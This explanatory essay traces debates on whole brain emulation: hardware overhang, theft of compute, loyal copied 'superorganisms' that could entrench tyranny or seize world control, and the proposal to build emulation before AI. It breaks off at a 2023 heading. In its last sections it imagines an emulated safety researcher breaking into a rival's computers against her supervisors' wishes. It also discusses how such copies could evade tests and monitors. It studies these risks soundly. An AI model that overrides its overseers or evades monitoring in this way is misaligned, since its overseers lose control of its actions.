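A *hardware overhang* is a stock of cheap computing power already in place when the software that can use it arrives. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg analysed the idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a 2010 conference talk mainly about AI. Several AI researchers had argued that processing power beyond that of the human brain would soon be cheap, that software of human ability would follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program them. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

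Sandberg summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), where "singularity" means a runaway rise in machine intelligence. If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will not have the computing power to run many copies, and growth will at first be limited by the supply of chips. If software holds AI back, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough, so whoever finds the missing idea can run many copies at once, or very fast ones. Someone pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late, sharp transition. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth one.

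He supported the software view by pointing out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Progress seemed to depend on rare ideas that had to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten. This evidence is now much less convincing for AI, because much of the later progress came from training larger networks on more chips. It is more persuasive for emulation, because although a larger computer can run a more detailed model of a synapse, someone still has to measure what the synapse does.

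Sandberg noted that emulation could suffer from an overhang too. More work on scanning and neuroscience might bring emulation forward to a time when computing was still the limit, but if the neuroscience stalled, emulation would arrive as late and as suddenly as the AI he was worried about. If the roadmap's trends held, a twenty-year delay would multiply the number of copies a dollar can run by 1,300 to 250,000. Hanson's claim that delay increases inequality relies on the same growth.

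### The odds of each order

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to quantify these possibilities. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. Each of the 100,000 runs drew a required level of detail, a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for chip prices, and a date within 30 years when serious research on scanning whole brains would begin. Scanning then took about 10 years, give or take 10, and the time needed for the neuroscience had three times that spread. An emulation appeared once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

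Half of the runs of Sandberg's model that produced an emulation did so before 2064, and only 2.4 per cent did so before 2040. Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. But when Sandberg used a different record of past computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent and computing in only 32 per cent. The most likely order therefore depends on which price record the model uses, and Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses.

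The model is more informative about the consequences of each order. Sandberg thought emulations would start to compete with human workers when they cost about a million dollars each, so he calculated how many a million dollars would run on the day they arrived. When computing came last, the number was between a thousandth and one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it was often in the hundreds and sometimes in the billions. The billions came from runs of the model in which the brain proved unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough followed decades of progress in chips, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them.

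In most runs an emulation also used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more electricity than the whole world generates. That makes secrecy harder in the early, computing-limited cases, because a developer can't hide a group of power stations. A neuroscience breakthrough has no such visible sign, and Sandberg pointed out that it could come after a long period in which most people had dismissed the field.

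### Slower processors and more brains

Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, approached the subject with a security specialist's concerns. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of research. Broadly, they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

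Eckersley repeated a year later that emulations can run faster the later the technology arrives, according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Their speed matters separately from how many emulations there are. A court can hear a dispute between companies whose emulated staff think at human speed, but if the staff think a thousand times faster, a three-month hearing lasts 250 years for them.

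Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. If laboratories had already scanned 5,000 volunteers when it became possible to turn a scan into a working model, emulations of 5,000 people with different loyalties and opinions could start running that day. If the model came before the scans, copies of the first person scanned might fill thousands of jobs before the second person's emulation was ready.

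A varied population spreads power only if no single owner controls all its members. An institute that held all 5,000 scans would have a more diverse workforce but just as much control. Requiring that each volunteer, or a trustee, receive a copy of the scan might spread control more than scanning more people would.

The advice to scan first also conflicts with the advice to go early. If the scans are finished before the theory needed to use them, neuroscience comes last, which Sandberg's model associates with an overhang and short warning. The two are compatible only if scanning runs ahead of modelling and both finish before computers are cheap. Laboratories could then scan many people during the years when nobody could afford to run more than one or two emulations.

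### Stealing computers and stealing copies

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the danger depends closely on computer security. They considered emulation comparatively safe if the owners of processing time can enforce their property rights in practice, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

Computer theft would matter so much because a group of emulations could use any computer it stole to run more members. Human organisations grow slowly, partly because leaders have to find, train and manage people. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley suggested that an emulation with a thousand times the resources might have a thousand times the capacity, since its copies would share its goals and need less managing. Open Philanthropy's notes call the whole subject extremely speculative.

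If each member of a group of 100 emulated programmers could break into computers and seize enough hardware every month to run one more copy, the group would have 200 members after one month and about 100,000 after ten. If owners could defend their machines, the group would have to buy or rent hardware and could grow only as fast as it earned money.

Easy theft would also give peaceful groups a reason to attack. Eckersley worried that emulations afraid of a rival would strike first, and that the fighting would then escalate in ways nobody had planned. A state that feared a neighbour's emulations would take over its data centres within days might likewise attack before finding out whether they intended to.

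A thief could also take the emulation itself. Copying a level 4 file could take a week even over a very fast connection, and the owner might notice, though someone inside the building could copy it onto a few hundred large disks instead. The owner can't recover a stolen copy by changing a password. If the emulation is of an official, the thief could question it, restart it from the same state whenever it refused to answer, and try another approach.

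A stolen emulation is worth little to someone who can't run it. If running it costs a billion dollars a year, only another government or a very large company could use it, but at $10,000 a year, almost any criminal group could. The overhang makes theft of both computers and emulations more dangerous, because it increases what each stolen computer can do and the number of people who could run a stolen emulation.

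### When to publish

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depended on security. They thought open technology would be safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They found some arguments for the more hopeful view and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

If computers are secure, publishing the code would prevent a single developer from being the only one able to use the overhang. A hundred laboratories could start in the same month, and none would get a year alone with 100,000 workers. If computers are insecure, a thief could hack into a data centre for the hardware and run the published code on it. The cases for and against openness are therefore both strongest when hardware is cheap. When each emulation costs a billion a year, free software changes little,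 because few people could afford to run it.

Openness might also delay the technology. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a firm would be unlikely to pay for emulation unless it had a good chance of owning what it developed. If they were right, publishing everything would drive away private funding that could bring emulation sooner, unless governments or charities replaced it. A developer could compromise by publishing the software that runs a brain while keeping the scans private. This would protect the people scanned but leave control with whoever had a scanner or a collection of brains.

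*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, that nobody can reach a full emulation without first producing partial ones, and that these would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. Keeping the computers secure would not prevent this, since the developers could read the published work.

### The same assumptions in 2026

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to hurry assumed that neuroscience could catch up while computing was still expensive, and some of that time remains. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one human emulation would need as much computing as 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips provide, at 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. That is 175 million to 700 million dollars a year, so the developer with a billion to spend could run between one and five. Computing equal to ten million H100s would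 run only 250 to 1,000 emulations. Even if someone produced a scan and a working model tomorrow, computing would still limit how many emulations could run, so the start would be slow.

Nobody is close to producing a human emulation. Asimov Press reports that emulation models of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but according to the memo, experts expect a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AI doesn't speed up the work. If the roadmap's trends continued for twenty more years, the yearly cost of an emulation would fall to between 700 and 500,000 dollars. A billion dollars a year would then run at least 2,000 emulations and possibly more than a million. Chip prices may not fall that far, but on present evidence neuroscience or scanning looks more likely than computing to come last, which Eckersley and Sandberg had hoped to avoid.

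The companies that have built data centres for AI would own much of that overhang. AI's lead also means that owners of emulations would have to defend them against automated attackers as well as human ones. Soon after the 2014 paper appeared, a contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science fiction forum, suggested that a capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation fairly easily.

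People already steal processing time. In 2018, the security firm RedLock found that intruders had been using Tesla's cloud account to mine cryptocurrency. Mining can be split into independent pieces that run on scattered machines, but the neurons in an emulation constantly exchange signals, so its chips need fast connections to one another. By the memo's estimate, a thief would have to take over at least 10,000 linked chips and keep control of them, even though the owner could switch off the power. Processing time on that scale is therefore fairly safe from theft. If an emulation needed a thousandth as many chips, 10 to 40 would be enough, and a stolen emulation could run unnoticed in someone else's cloud account.

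## 2010 and 2011: Whether one group of loyal copies could take control

An owner who keeps thieves away from the computers must still trust the emulations running on them, just as a dictator must trust the people who work for him. He can't guard the palace, read everyone's mail and arrest the opposition by himself, so he depends on officers who might take bribes, side with protesters or want to replace him. In his 2010 paper, Shulman argued that copying emulations could free a ruler from this dependence.

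He argues that an operator could save an emulation's state, test it for skill and loyalty, and make as many copies as there are posts to fill. The operator would replace each copy with a fresh one before experience could change its values. Such copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service whose members all want the same thing. Groups organised like this would also be more productive, so they would spread through markets and competition between nations. They might eventually combine into a single world authority.

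Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar he gave in Oxford in January 2010, he compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body. A copy would accept deletion at the end of its shift, much as a skin cell dies on schedule while the body carries on. Shulman doubted that emulation would arrive before AI, but wanted to work out what would follow if it did.

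### Bostrom's competition and Caplan's dictators

The competitive part of the argument builds on *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). Bostrom, who also co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, asked whether evolution would keep producing beings that anyone would care about. Like Hanson, he expected unlimited copying to push incomes down to subsistence. Any trait that helped a copy earn slightly more would then spread.

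Bostrom described two ways this could go wrong. In one, emulations stop doing their own arithmetic and hire a specialised module taken from another mind, then later hire modules for language and personal decisions. Anyone who insists on doing her own thinking is like a hobbyist who grows her own vegetables, and more efficient competitors displace her. The result could be a complex society with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but love, jokes and games disappear because non-stop drudgery pays better.

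Bostrom argued only that nobody had good grounds for ruling out either possibility. A government could resist by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. But it would then produce less than rival countries without the policy, and would eventually fall behind or drop it. He concluded that only a *singleton*, a world in which one decision-making body holds final authority, could control evolution.

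In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton's governing body must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. He thought some kind of singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but warned that a bad one would have no neighbours to invade it, take in refugees or set a better example, as other countries can when one has a terrible government.

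For the worst case, Shulman cites Caplan, who later opposed Hanson in the argument over slavery. Caplan wrote in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with emulations could skip this step for his officials by finding one willing servant and copying her.

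Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asked whether this was luck. In excerpts published by Econlib as *What the Future Holds*, he argued that succession is the key to such a regime's survival. Stalin's and Mao's successors both relaxed the terror. A regime could try to raise more faithful heirs by shielding them from foreign ideas, but heirs ignorant of the outside world would let the country fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore worried most about technology that solves the succession problem and about movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

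Emulation could solve the succession problem, because a saved official doesn't age. It could also ease Caplan's dilemma. A regime could send a copy of a minister to study foreign factories, keep the copy's technical report, and delete the copy before it could spread support for free elections at home.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He repeated the figure in a post on Econlib (2008), where he warned that uniting the world against other catastrophes might be more dangerous than the catastrophes themselves. The estimate covers every route to such a government, and by his own account it is a guess.

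### Testing an official before copying her

A saved emulation can take the same test thousands of times, each time from the same moment and with no memory of the earlier attempts. A human candidate for a sensitive job, by contrast, knows when she is being vetted and remembers it afterwards. Shulman's list of vetting methods includes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.

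Suppose a ministry runs 10,000 copies of a prospective guard, offers each one a different bribe, and none accepts. By a standard statistical rule, the chance that she would accept a bribe of this sort is very probably below 3 in 10,000, which is stronger evidence than any employer has had about a human guard.

The figure covers only situations that resemble the tests, and identical guards tend to fail in the same situations. If 1 per cent of a human force of a million is disloyal, the 10,000 traitors are scattered and don't know whom to trust. In a force copied from one saved state, a lie or an argument that persuades one guard may persuade every guard who hears it. An enemy who stole the file could run the same tests to find one that works. A guard tempted to join a coup would also have a better idea than a human plotter of what her fellow guards would decide.

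Resetting deals with a separate problem, which is that even a well-tested copy will change with experience. A prison guard who starts out loyal may come to pity the prisoners. If the operator replaces her every evening with a copy saved that morning, she never knows them for longer than a day.

To explain why anyone would agree to this, Shulman points to philosophers who think that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, whatever body or machine carries them. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard the deletion of a one-day copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion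 as a soldier accepts the risk of death, knowing that another copy would carry on with their life.

The survey is weak evidence of how people would behave if they actually faced deletion. It doesn't need to be strong, though, because a project that can copy one person a million times needs only one suitable volunteer.

A group of loyal copies needs a volunteer whose aims don't depend on which copy achieves them. A dictator who wants to rule personally might not get loyal officials by copying himself, because each copy would also want to rule, and they can't all do so. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply to Shulman similarly argued that a crowd of identical psychopaths would gain little from being identical. Shulman thought that training could strengthen shared aims after the first copies existed. Even a selfish emulation who planned to split into two, and cared equally about both future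 copies, would want each to care about the other.

### Why loyal groups might spread

A group whose members accept deletion can use methods that other workers would resist. Shulman thought that restarting copies from a saved, rested state might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. If a job needs background reading, the operator lets one copy do the reading, saves that copy, and starts the next copies from it.

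Shulman expected more from experiments in training than from restarting copies, because restarting raises output only once, while gains from training accumulate. A group could teach a thousand or a million copies of one person by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. If each round improved performance by 5 per cent, twenty rounds would make the workers more than two and a half times as productive. The experimenters could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of the altered copies to end up impaired or mentally ill, so this research would depend on subjects who had agreed in advance that failures should be deleted.

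Once competition had pushed wages down to subsistence, a small advantage of this kind would be enough for a superorganism to outbid other emulations for hardware. A superorganism could also protect its investment in training without help from the courts. An ordinary worker with valuable new training might copy herself until her wage collapsed, or sell a copy to a pirate, but a superorganism's members would do neither because they shared the group's aims.

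A government could forbid all this, but Shulman expected competition between nations to defeat the ban. If a permissive country's economy doubled every month and a cautious neighbour's every two months, the permissive country's economy would grow 64-fold relative to its neighbour's in a year. The neighbour would have to drop its rules or accept being at the other country's mercy. The pressure is much weaker at ordinary growth rates, since a country growing at 3 per cent a year needs about 70 years to double its size relative to one growing at 2 per cent. This part of his argument therefore depends on the explosive growth that Hanson predicted and Caplan disputed.

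Shulman also argues that superorganisms would win because they could tolerate terrible wars. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A first strike would destroy the other side completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If the attackers care mainly about themselves, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death, which is a strong reason not to strike. In a superorganism, the survivors would use captured resources to build new hardware and restore the missing members, so the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. If the survivors doubled their numbers monthly, the population would recover in under four months.

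This example depends largely on the saved files. Emulations who cared only about themselves could also store backups in distant places, and many might count being restored as surviving. Emulation would therefore make threats against a population less effective, but a superorganism would still fear losing all its files, or the factories that could rebuild its computers, so an opponent could target those.

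### Permanent tyranny or enforceable treaties

Shulman thought a state might assign one loyal copy to watch every resident. Whether this is possible depends on the price of hardware. At 10,000 dollars a year per emulation, watching ten million people would cost 100 billion dollars a year, which a rich state could pay. At the 2026 estimate of at least 175 million dollars a year, the same surveillance would cost more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Even at that price, a ruler could still afford copies for a few critical posts, such as the command of the palace guard or control of the weapons.

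The watchers could enforce almost any policy. Shulman's examples include a ban on weapons of mass destruction, limits on copying, a liberal democratic constitution, and "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". To protect a constitution, a state might choose officers who had refused every unlawful order in thousands of staged tests, and reset them often enough that no president could gradually corrupt them. A would-be dictator would then have no officers willing to make unlawful arrests.

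The same officers might also refuse to carry out legitimate changes. If they came from a scan made in 2050, they would apply the scanned person's understanding of freedom for as long as they held their posts, and voters could replace them only if the officers obeyed. Whoever chose the saved state, and whoever could order a new one, would have more power than the legislature.

Shulman also suggested using copies to enforce treaties. Suppose two states distrust each other, and each is governed by copies of a different person. They want to ban a dangerous weapon, but neither will admit foreign inspectors, who might study its defences and report back.

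His solution is a joint team of inspectors that includes copies from both governments. The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. They all examine the same sensory feeds, and each has an independent way to warn the outside world if another party cheats. Their messages must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. The operators regularly return the inspectors to saved states so that they forget any military secrets they have seen.

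The reset would be a real advance, because human inspectors can't forget a secret on request. But publishing the code helps only if both states know that the computer is running that code, and whoever built the computer might have hidden a recorder in it. The two states would have to build or check the hardware together before either could rely on the team.

Shulman argued that these arrangements could grow into a singleton by agreement if more governments joined. He thought emulations would have a strong motive to form one, because unchecked competition would push every group to adopt risky alterations to its members' minds. But competition might already have changed the emulations' values by the time they succeeded. He therefore recommended choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that whatever they built would keep some human influence.

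### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) replied that shared values don't guarantee coordination. Two identical firefighters who both want to search every room of a smoke-filled building may still search the same room twice. He also pointed to signs in biology and in human organisations that values get harder to keep aligned as a group grows. Loyalty, for example, is usually strong within a team or firm and much weaker across a nation.

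That pattern comes from creatures that couldn't copy a trained adult, so it may understate what emulations could do. The trillions of cells in a body all descend from a single cell, and they cooperate. Hanson expected that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate somewhat better as a result. But he saw no reason for the process to continue until one group covered the world.

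Hanson's objection to resetting is that it throws away what the copies learn. Suppose a ministry copies an engineer, and one copy spends a year on radar while another spends it on harbours. He doubted there would be an easy way to merge the two copies into one mind that knew both subjects. The ministry could keep both specialists, whose values might drift apart, or restore the original engineer, who knows neither subject and has only their notes. An emulation that is the best on average across all jobs may also be much worse at each job than a specialist in that job.

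Shulman's own method of saving a worker again after training answers part of this. The operator can test the new state for loyalty and copy it instead of going back to the old one. This is more practical when many workers share a state. Suppose a thorough test takes 1,000 hours of running time and operators repeat it monthly. A million identical guards working around the clock do 720 million hours of work a month, so the test adds very little. A specialist with no duplicates works only 720 hours in that time, less than the test itself takes.

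Securing loyalty by copying would therefore have few drawbacks for guards, censors and junior officials, but serious ones for scientists and engineers. This weakens Shulman's claim that superorganisms would take over the economy, but does little to address the worry that loyal copies could serve as police.

Hanson also thought that making a mind more loyal would probably weaken its other abilities, perhaps its mental agility, because biological and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. That loss would plausibly matter in invention and management, but a ruler might be willing to accept it in a prison guard.

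Finally, he argued that contracts, property and trade could achieve most of the gains with less effort. Like the copied lawyer, an emulation could agree to the terms before being copied, including eviction if the copy can't pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived under a similar rule, since those who couldn't grow enough food starved. Hanson added that even a perfectly united family of copies would need property rights to protect it from theft or enslavement by other families. Once those rights existed, extending them to dealings within the family would take little extra effort.

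This is convincing for ordinary work. If a company controls the computer, it can end an accountant's one-hour copy on time whether or not the copy has accepted it. But someone has to enforce contracts, and a contract can't bind the officer who controls access to the computers in the same way, so her employer needs her to want to obey. Shulman's argument is strongest for the few posts on which everyone else's contracts depend.

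### One state or the whole world

A ruler who filled those posts with tested copies could be very hard to remove from within. Hanson later observed that governments fall when people who hold enough of the available military power agree to rebel. Copies of one officer could replace hundreds of commanders who might have rebelled. But an emulated army would be useless without robots or remotely operated weapons, and if humans had to fuel and repair these, the ruler would still need human crews.

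None of this gives the ruler power over other countries. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* separates three steps, in which a totalitarian regime emerges, comes to dominate much of the world, and makes its rule permanent. War, internal resistance and failed successions have ended such regimes. Loyal copies would help against resistance, and officials who don't age would help with succession. But the regime would also need better weapons, a larger economy or far more computers than its foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, in a rough calculation based mostly on advanced AI.

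Hanson returned to the question ten years after his reply to Shulman. Karnofsky had suggested that a government that controlled the virtual world where digital people live could reset that world whenever it was about to lose power. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), Hanson answered that this would be "crazy expensive" in a competitive economy. Emulations would do nearly all the useful work, and a population restored from an old copy would only know how to operate the equipment and institutions of its own time. Spying on everyone and restricting news would add to the costs, and rivals who avoided them would pull ahead.

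A comment beneath the post proposed resetting people's minds while keeping the results of their research. That would save the inventions but lose the practical skill of the people who made them. A regime could lose less skill by resetting only its guards, but its engineers could then change their minds about the regime.

Hanson accepted that the worry makes more sense for a world government, which has no competitors, and for places that are much cheaper to defend than to attack. He also thought that crowding most emulations into a few cities would make a world government more likely.

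Nuclear weapons already give some states a fairly cheap defence. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although the country is poor and isolated. Its nuclear arsenal now makes invasion extremely dangerous. Such a government with emulated guards would have much less to fear from its own generals or from a disputed succession, and it could last a very long time without conquering anyone.

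## The early 2010s: The proposal to build emulation before AI, and the case against it

Around 2010, some people feared that somebody would build an AI far more capable than any person before anyone knew how to make it pursue what people want, and that it might kill everyone. They hoped that a team of loyal copies, the kind of team that could also guard a dictator, could do the research to prevent that. An emulation would start with the motives of the person scanned, which are at least human and familiar. Its makers could pick somebody they trusted, copy her a thousand times, and set the copies to work on making AI safe.

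The idea was popular among the few people then thinking about it. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The workshop was part of the Singularity Summit, a conference for people already interested in such technologies, so the poll is weak evidence of wider opinion.

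Bostrom and Vincent Müller later asked survey respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing them to choose several. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46 per cent of the respondents from AGI conferences included emulation, while none of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did.

### Salamon and Shulman's talk

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a research charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prepared a talk on the proposal. Salamon gave it at the *AGI-11 Conference*, held from 3 to 7 August 2011 in Mountain View, California. MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript two and a half years later. The talk came the year after Shulman's paper on superorganisms, and it treats the same powers to copy and reset emulations as a possible route to safety.

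Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, start from an arms race in which each AI developer has a reason to skimp on safety, because a more careful one may lose. But a leader can be years ahead, as the United States was when it had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If a developer with a four-year lead reached emulation first, and had enough hardware to run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the rival caught up.

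The researchers would have 4,000 years to think, but their experiments would not speed up with them. If testing an idea required training a large AI system for a month, the wait would feel like 83 years to them, and they could run only 48 such tests one after another in four calendar years. They would have to make most of their progress by theory.

Salamon counted it as an advantage that emulations would have plenty of time to think and comparatively little computing power. This would give them a reason to design AI they understood deeply instead of relying on brute force. Computers would also seem slow to them, so they could more easily monitor the AI programs they were testing. This was a reasonable hope in 2011, but it looks weaker now that so much of what researchers know about AI comes from training large networks and seeing what they do.

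The other main advantage was that people could prepare for emulations years before the technology existed. Nobody in 2011 could design safeguards for an AI whose workings were unknown, but people already knew a lot about human psychology. They could plan how to select candidates for scanning, and design institutions in which emulations would gain by behaving well. Once the technology existed, they could vet candidates with the repeated tests that Shulman had described, and give each a carefully defined role. Salamon illustrated this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate. She called it a somewhat dystopian vision and allowed that moral objections might rule it out.

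She thought emulations might help even without such control. They could live indefinitely, so they might care more about the distant future, and they would already have seen one radical technology arrive.

### Why emulation would not last

Salamon and Shulman treated emulation as a temporary stage rather than a final goal. They divided possible futures into those that would last and those that would turn into something else, and they did not count emulation, or ordinary life as it was in 2011, among the lasting ones. Human extinction would last, and totalitarian rule might. The other two lasting outcomes follow an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, either under human control or out of it.

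The main reason is that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster. A world of emulations would therefore build AGI unless something permanently stopped the research. Emulations could also change in ways that made them less human. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program too tangled to improve cleanly. Operators could still try random variations and copy whatever worked. The talk also repeated Shulman's and Bostrom's earlier worries about a takeover by one family of copies and the loss of human values through competition.

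Salamon and Shulman thought that developing emulation before AI would probably make a good lasting outcome more likely. They were least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first.

Emulation requires hardware, imaging and computational neuroscience. Extra money would hardly affect hardware, since the chip industry was already so large, and imaging was becoming easier to automate. Computational neuroscience, which supplies the model, looked like the probable bottleneck, so funding might do the most there. Unfortunately, progress on all three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain, and a theory of how neurons learn would be especially useful to someone who wanted to build such an AI rather than copy a person. The talk ended by recommending that people investigate the strategy, not that they start a crash programme.

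### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom re-examined the proposal and was more doubtful. He considered three possible advantages of emulation: people would understand its abilities better than an AI's, it would inherit human motives, and it might arrive more gradually. He accepted that people know a great deal about ordinary human minds, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict how a mind would respond to changes meant to make it more capable.

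The gradual arrival is also hard to combine with the enormous head start for safety research in Salamon and Shulman's 4,000 years. Emulation would arrive gradually only if computing were the last obstacle, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped, whereas the 4,000 years require enough spare hardware to speed up a whole research team a thousandfold. At the 2026 estimate of at least $175 million a year for one emulation at human speed, a single researcher running a thousand times faster would cost at least $175 billion a year, if cost rises in line with speed.

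The first of Bostrom's two larger objections was that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead. A close copy of a whole brain would be something like a person, but according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an AI that borrows only a few key ideas from the brain may be very unlike a human. Bostrom expected such systems to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch, because their builders could imitate parts of the brain without knowing why they worked. Hanson had seen the ability to copy without understanding as emulation's great strength, but it is a strength only if the builders copy the entire person, including their motives.

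His second objection was that building emulation first means going through two dangerous transitions. Society would have to survive the arrival of emulations, with the risks of war and tyranny that Shulman described, and then the arrival of AI. The first transition is worth the danger only if it makes the second much safer.

To illustrate the comparison with invented probabilities, suppose that AI built directly by humans has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that the emulation transition has a 10 per cent chance, and that emulated researchers would then halve the risk from AI to 15 per cent. The chance of getting through both transitions is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. The total risk is therefore 23.5 per cent, which makes emulation first the better route. The other rows of the table change one or more of these guesses.

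| Invented assumptions | AI directly | Emulation transition | AI after emulation | Total, emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses | 30% | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Emulation is more dangerous | 30% | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Emulations help less with AI | 30% | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| AI is safer to begin with | 10% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |

Emulation first is worse in all three later rows. In the last one, emulations still halve the risk from AI, but that risk is so small that halving it doesn't make up for the risk of the extra transition. If emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and halves the risk from AI, it is the better route only when the risk of going straight to AI is above about 18 per cent. Bostrom similarly concluded, without figures, that the route should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humans handling AI by themselves.

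Funding emulation could also increase the risk, because the research might produce brain-inspired AI first. Using the first row's figures again, suppose a large research programme has a 20 per cent chance of producing emulation first, a 30 per cent chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. If brain-inspired AI carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the programme raises the overall risk from 30 per cent to 31.7 per cent, even though emulation would have been the best outcome. To reduce the risk, the programme would have to be more than one and a half times as likely to produce emulation as to produce brain-inspired AI. But if brain-inspired AI is no more dangerous than other kinds of AI, the same programme lowers the risk to 28.7 per cent. Since 2014, the debate has largely been about what these probabilities are.

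### Whom to trust

The risk of the emulation transition depends partly on who the first emulations are, and therefore on who chooses them. The owner of the scanner would probably choose. A company might pick one of its founders, and a defence ministry might pick an officer with a long record of following orders. Each would describe its choice as a trusted person, but people in a rival country would have no reason to agree.

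A similar question came up at a workshop held in March 2019 by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people or the public as a whole should control AI. Goertzel favoured the public. He observed that control had in fact gone to a small group of corporate and military leaders who happened to take it and had not been selected for wisdom. Keith Wiley, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted that majority rule would be better, because minorities might have to live under AI that served the majority. Neither arrangement offers an obvious way to pick a person everyone would accept as the template for a thousand researchers.

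Suppose the choosers do their best anyway and find a scientist who has been honest and generous for thirty years. She behaved well while colleagues could refuse to help her, the police could arrest her, and she could do only one person's work. As an emulation with many copies, she would need far fewer colleagues. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, she would experience 19 years between weekly meetings with her supervisors.

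She might also take power for what she considered good reasons. Her job is to prevent a catastrophe. If she learns that a rival is about to launch an unsafe AI, and her supervisors want another week to discuss it, she may believe that everyone will die unless she breaks into the rival's computers. Even a conscientious person might be dangerous in that position. Operators could test saved copies of her in this situation, but each copy would know that such tests were possible, and none would actually hold the power being offered.

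She may not stay the same person, either. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, suggested that very capable emulations might not be quite human. A project in a race would be tempted to give up part of an emulation's humanity if doing so brought some other advantage. Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, opened the workshop by raising the possibility that one malicious person, once emulated, could dominate everyone else.

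A project could make abuse less likely by scanning several people with different loyalties and requiring them to agree before acting. Human reviewers could approve each important step, or a separate body could control access to the hardware. But all of these safeguards take time. If the emulations may act only as fast as human reviewers can follow, the 4,000-year lead shrinks back towards four years.

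### The revival in 2023

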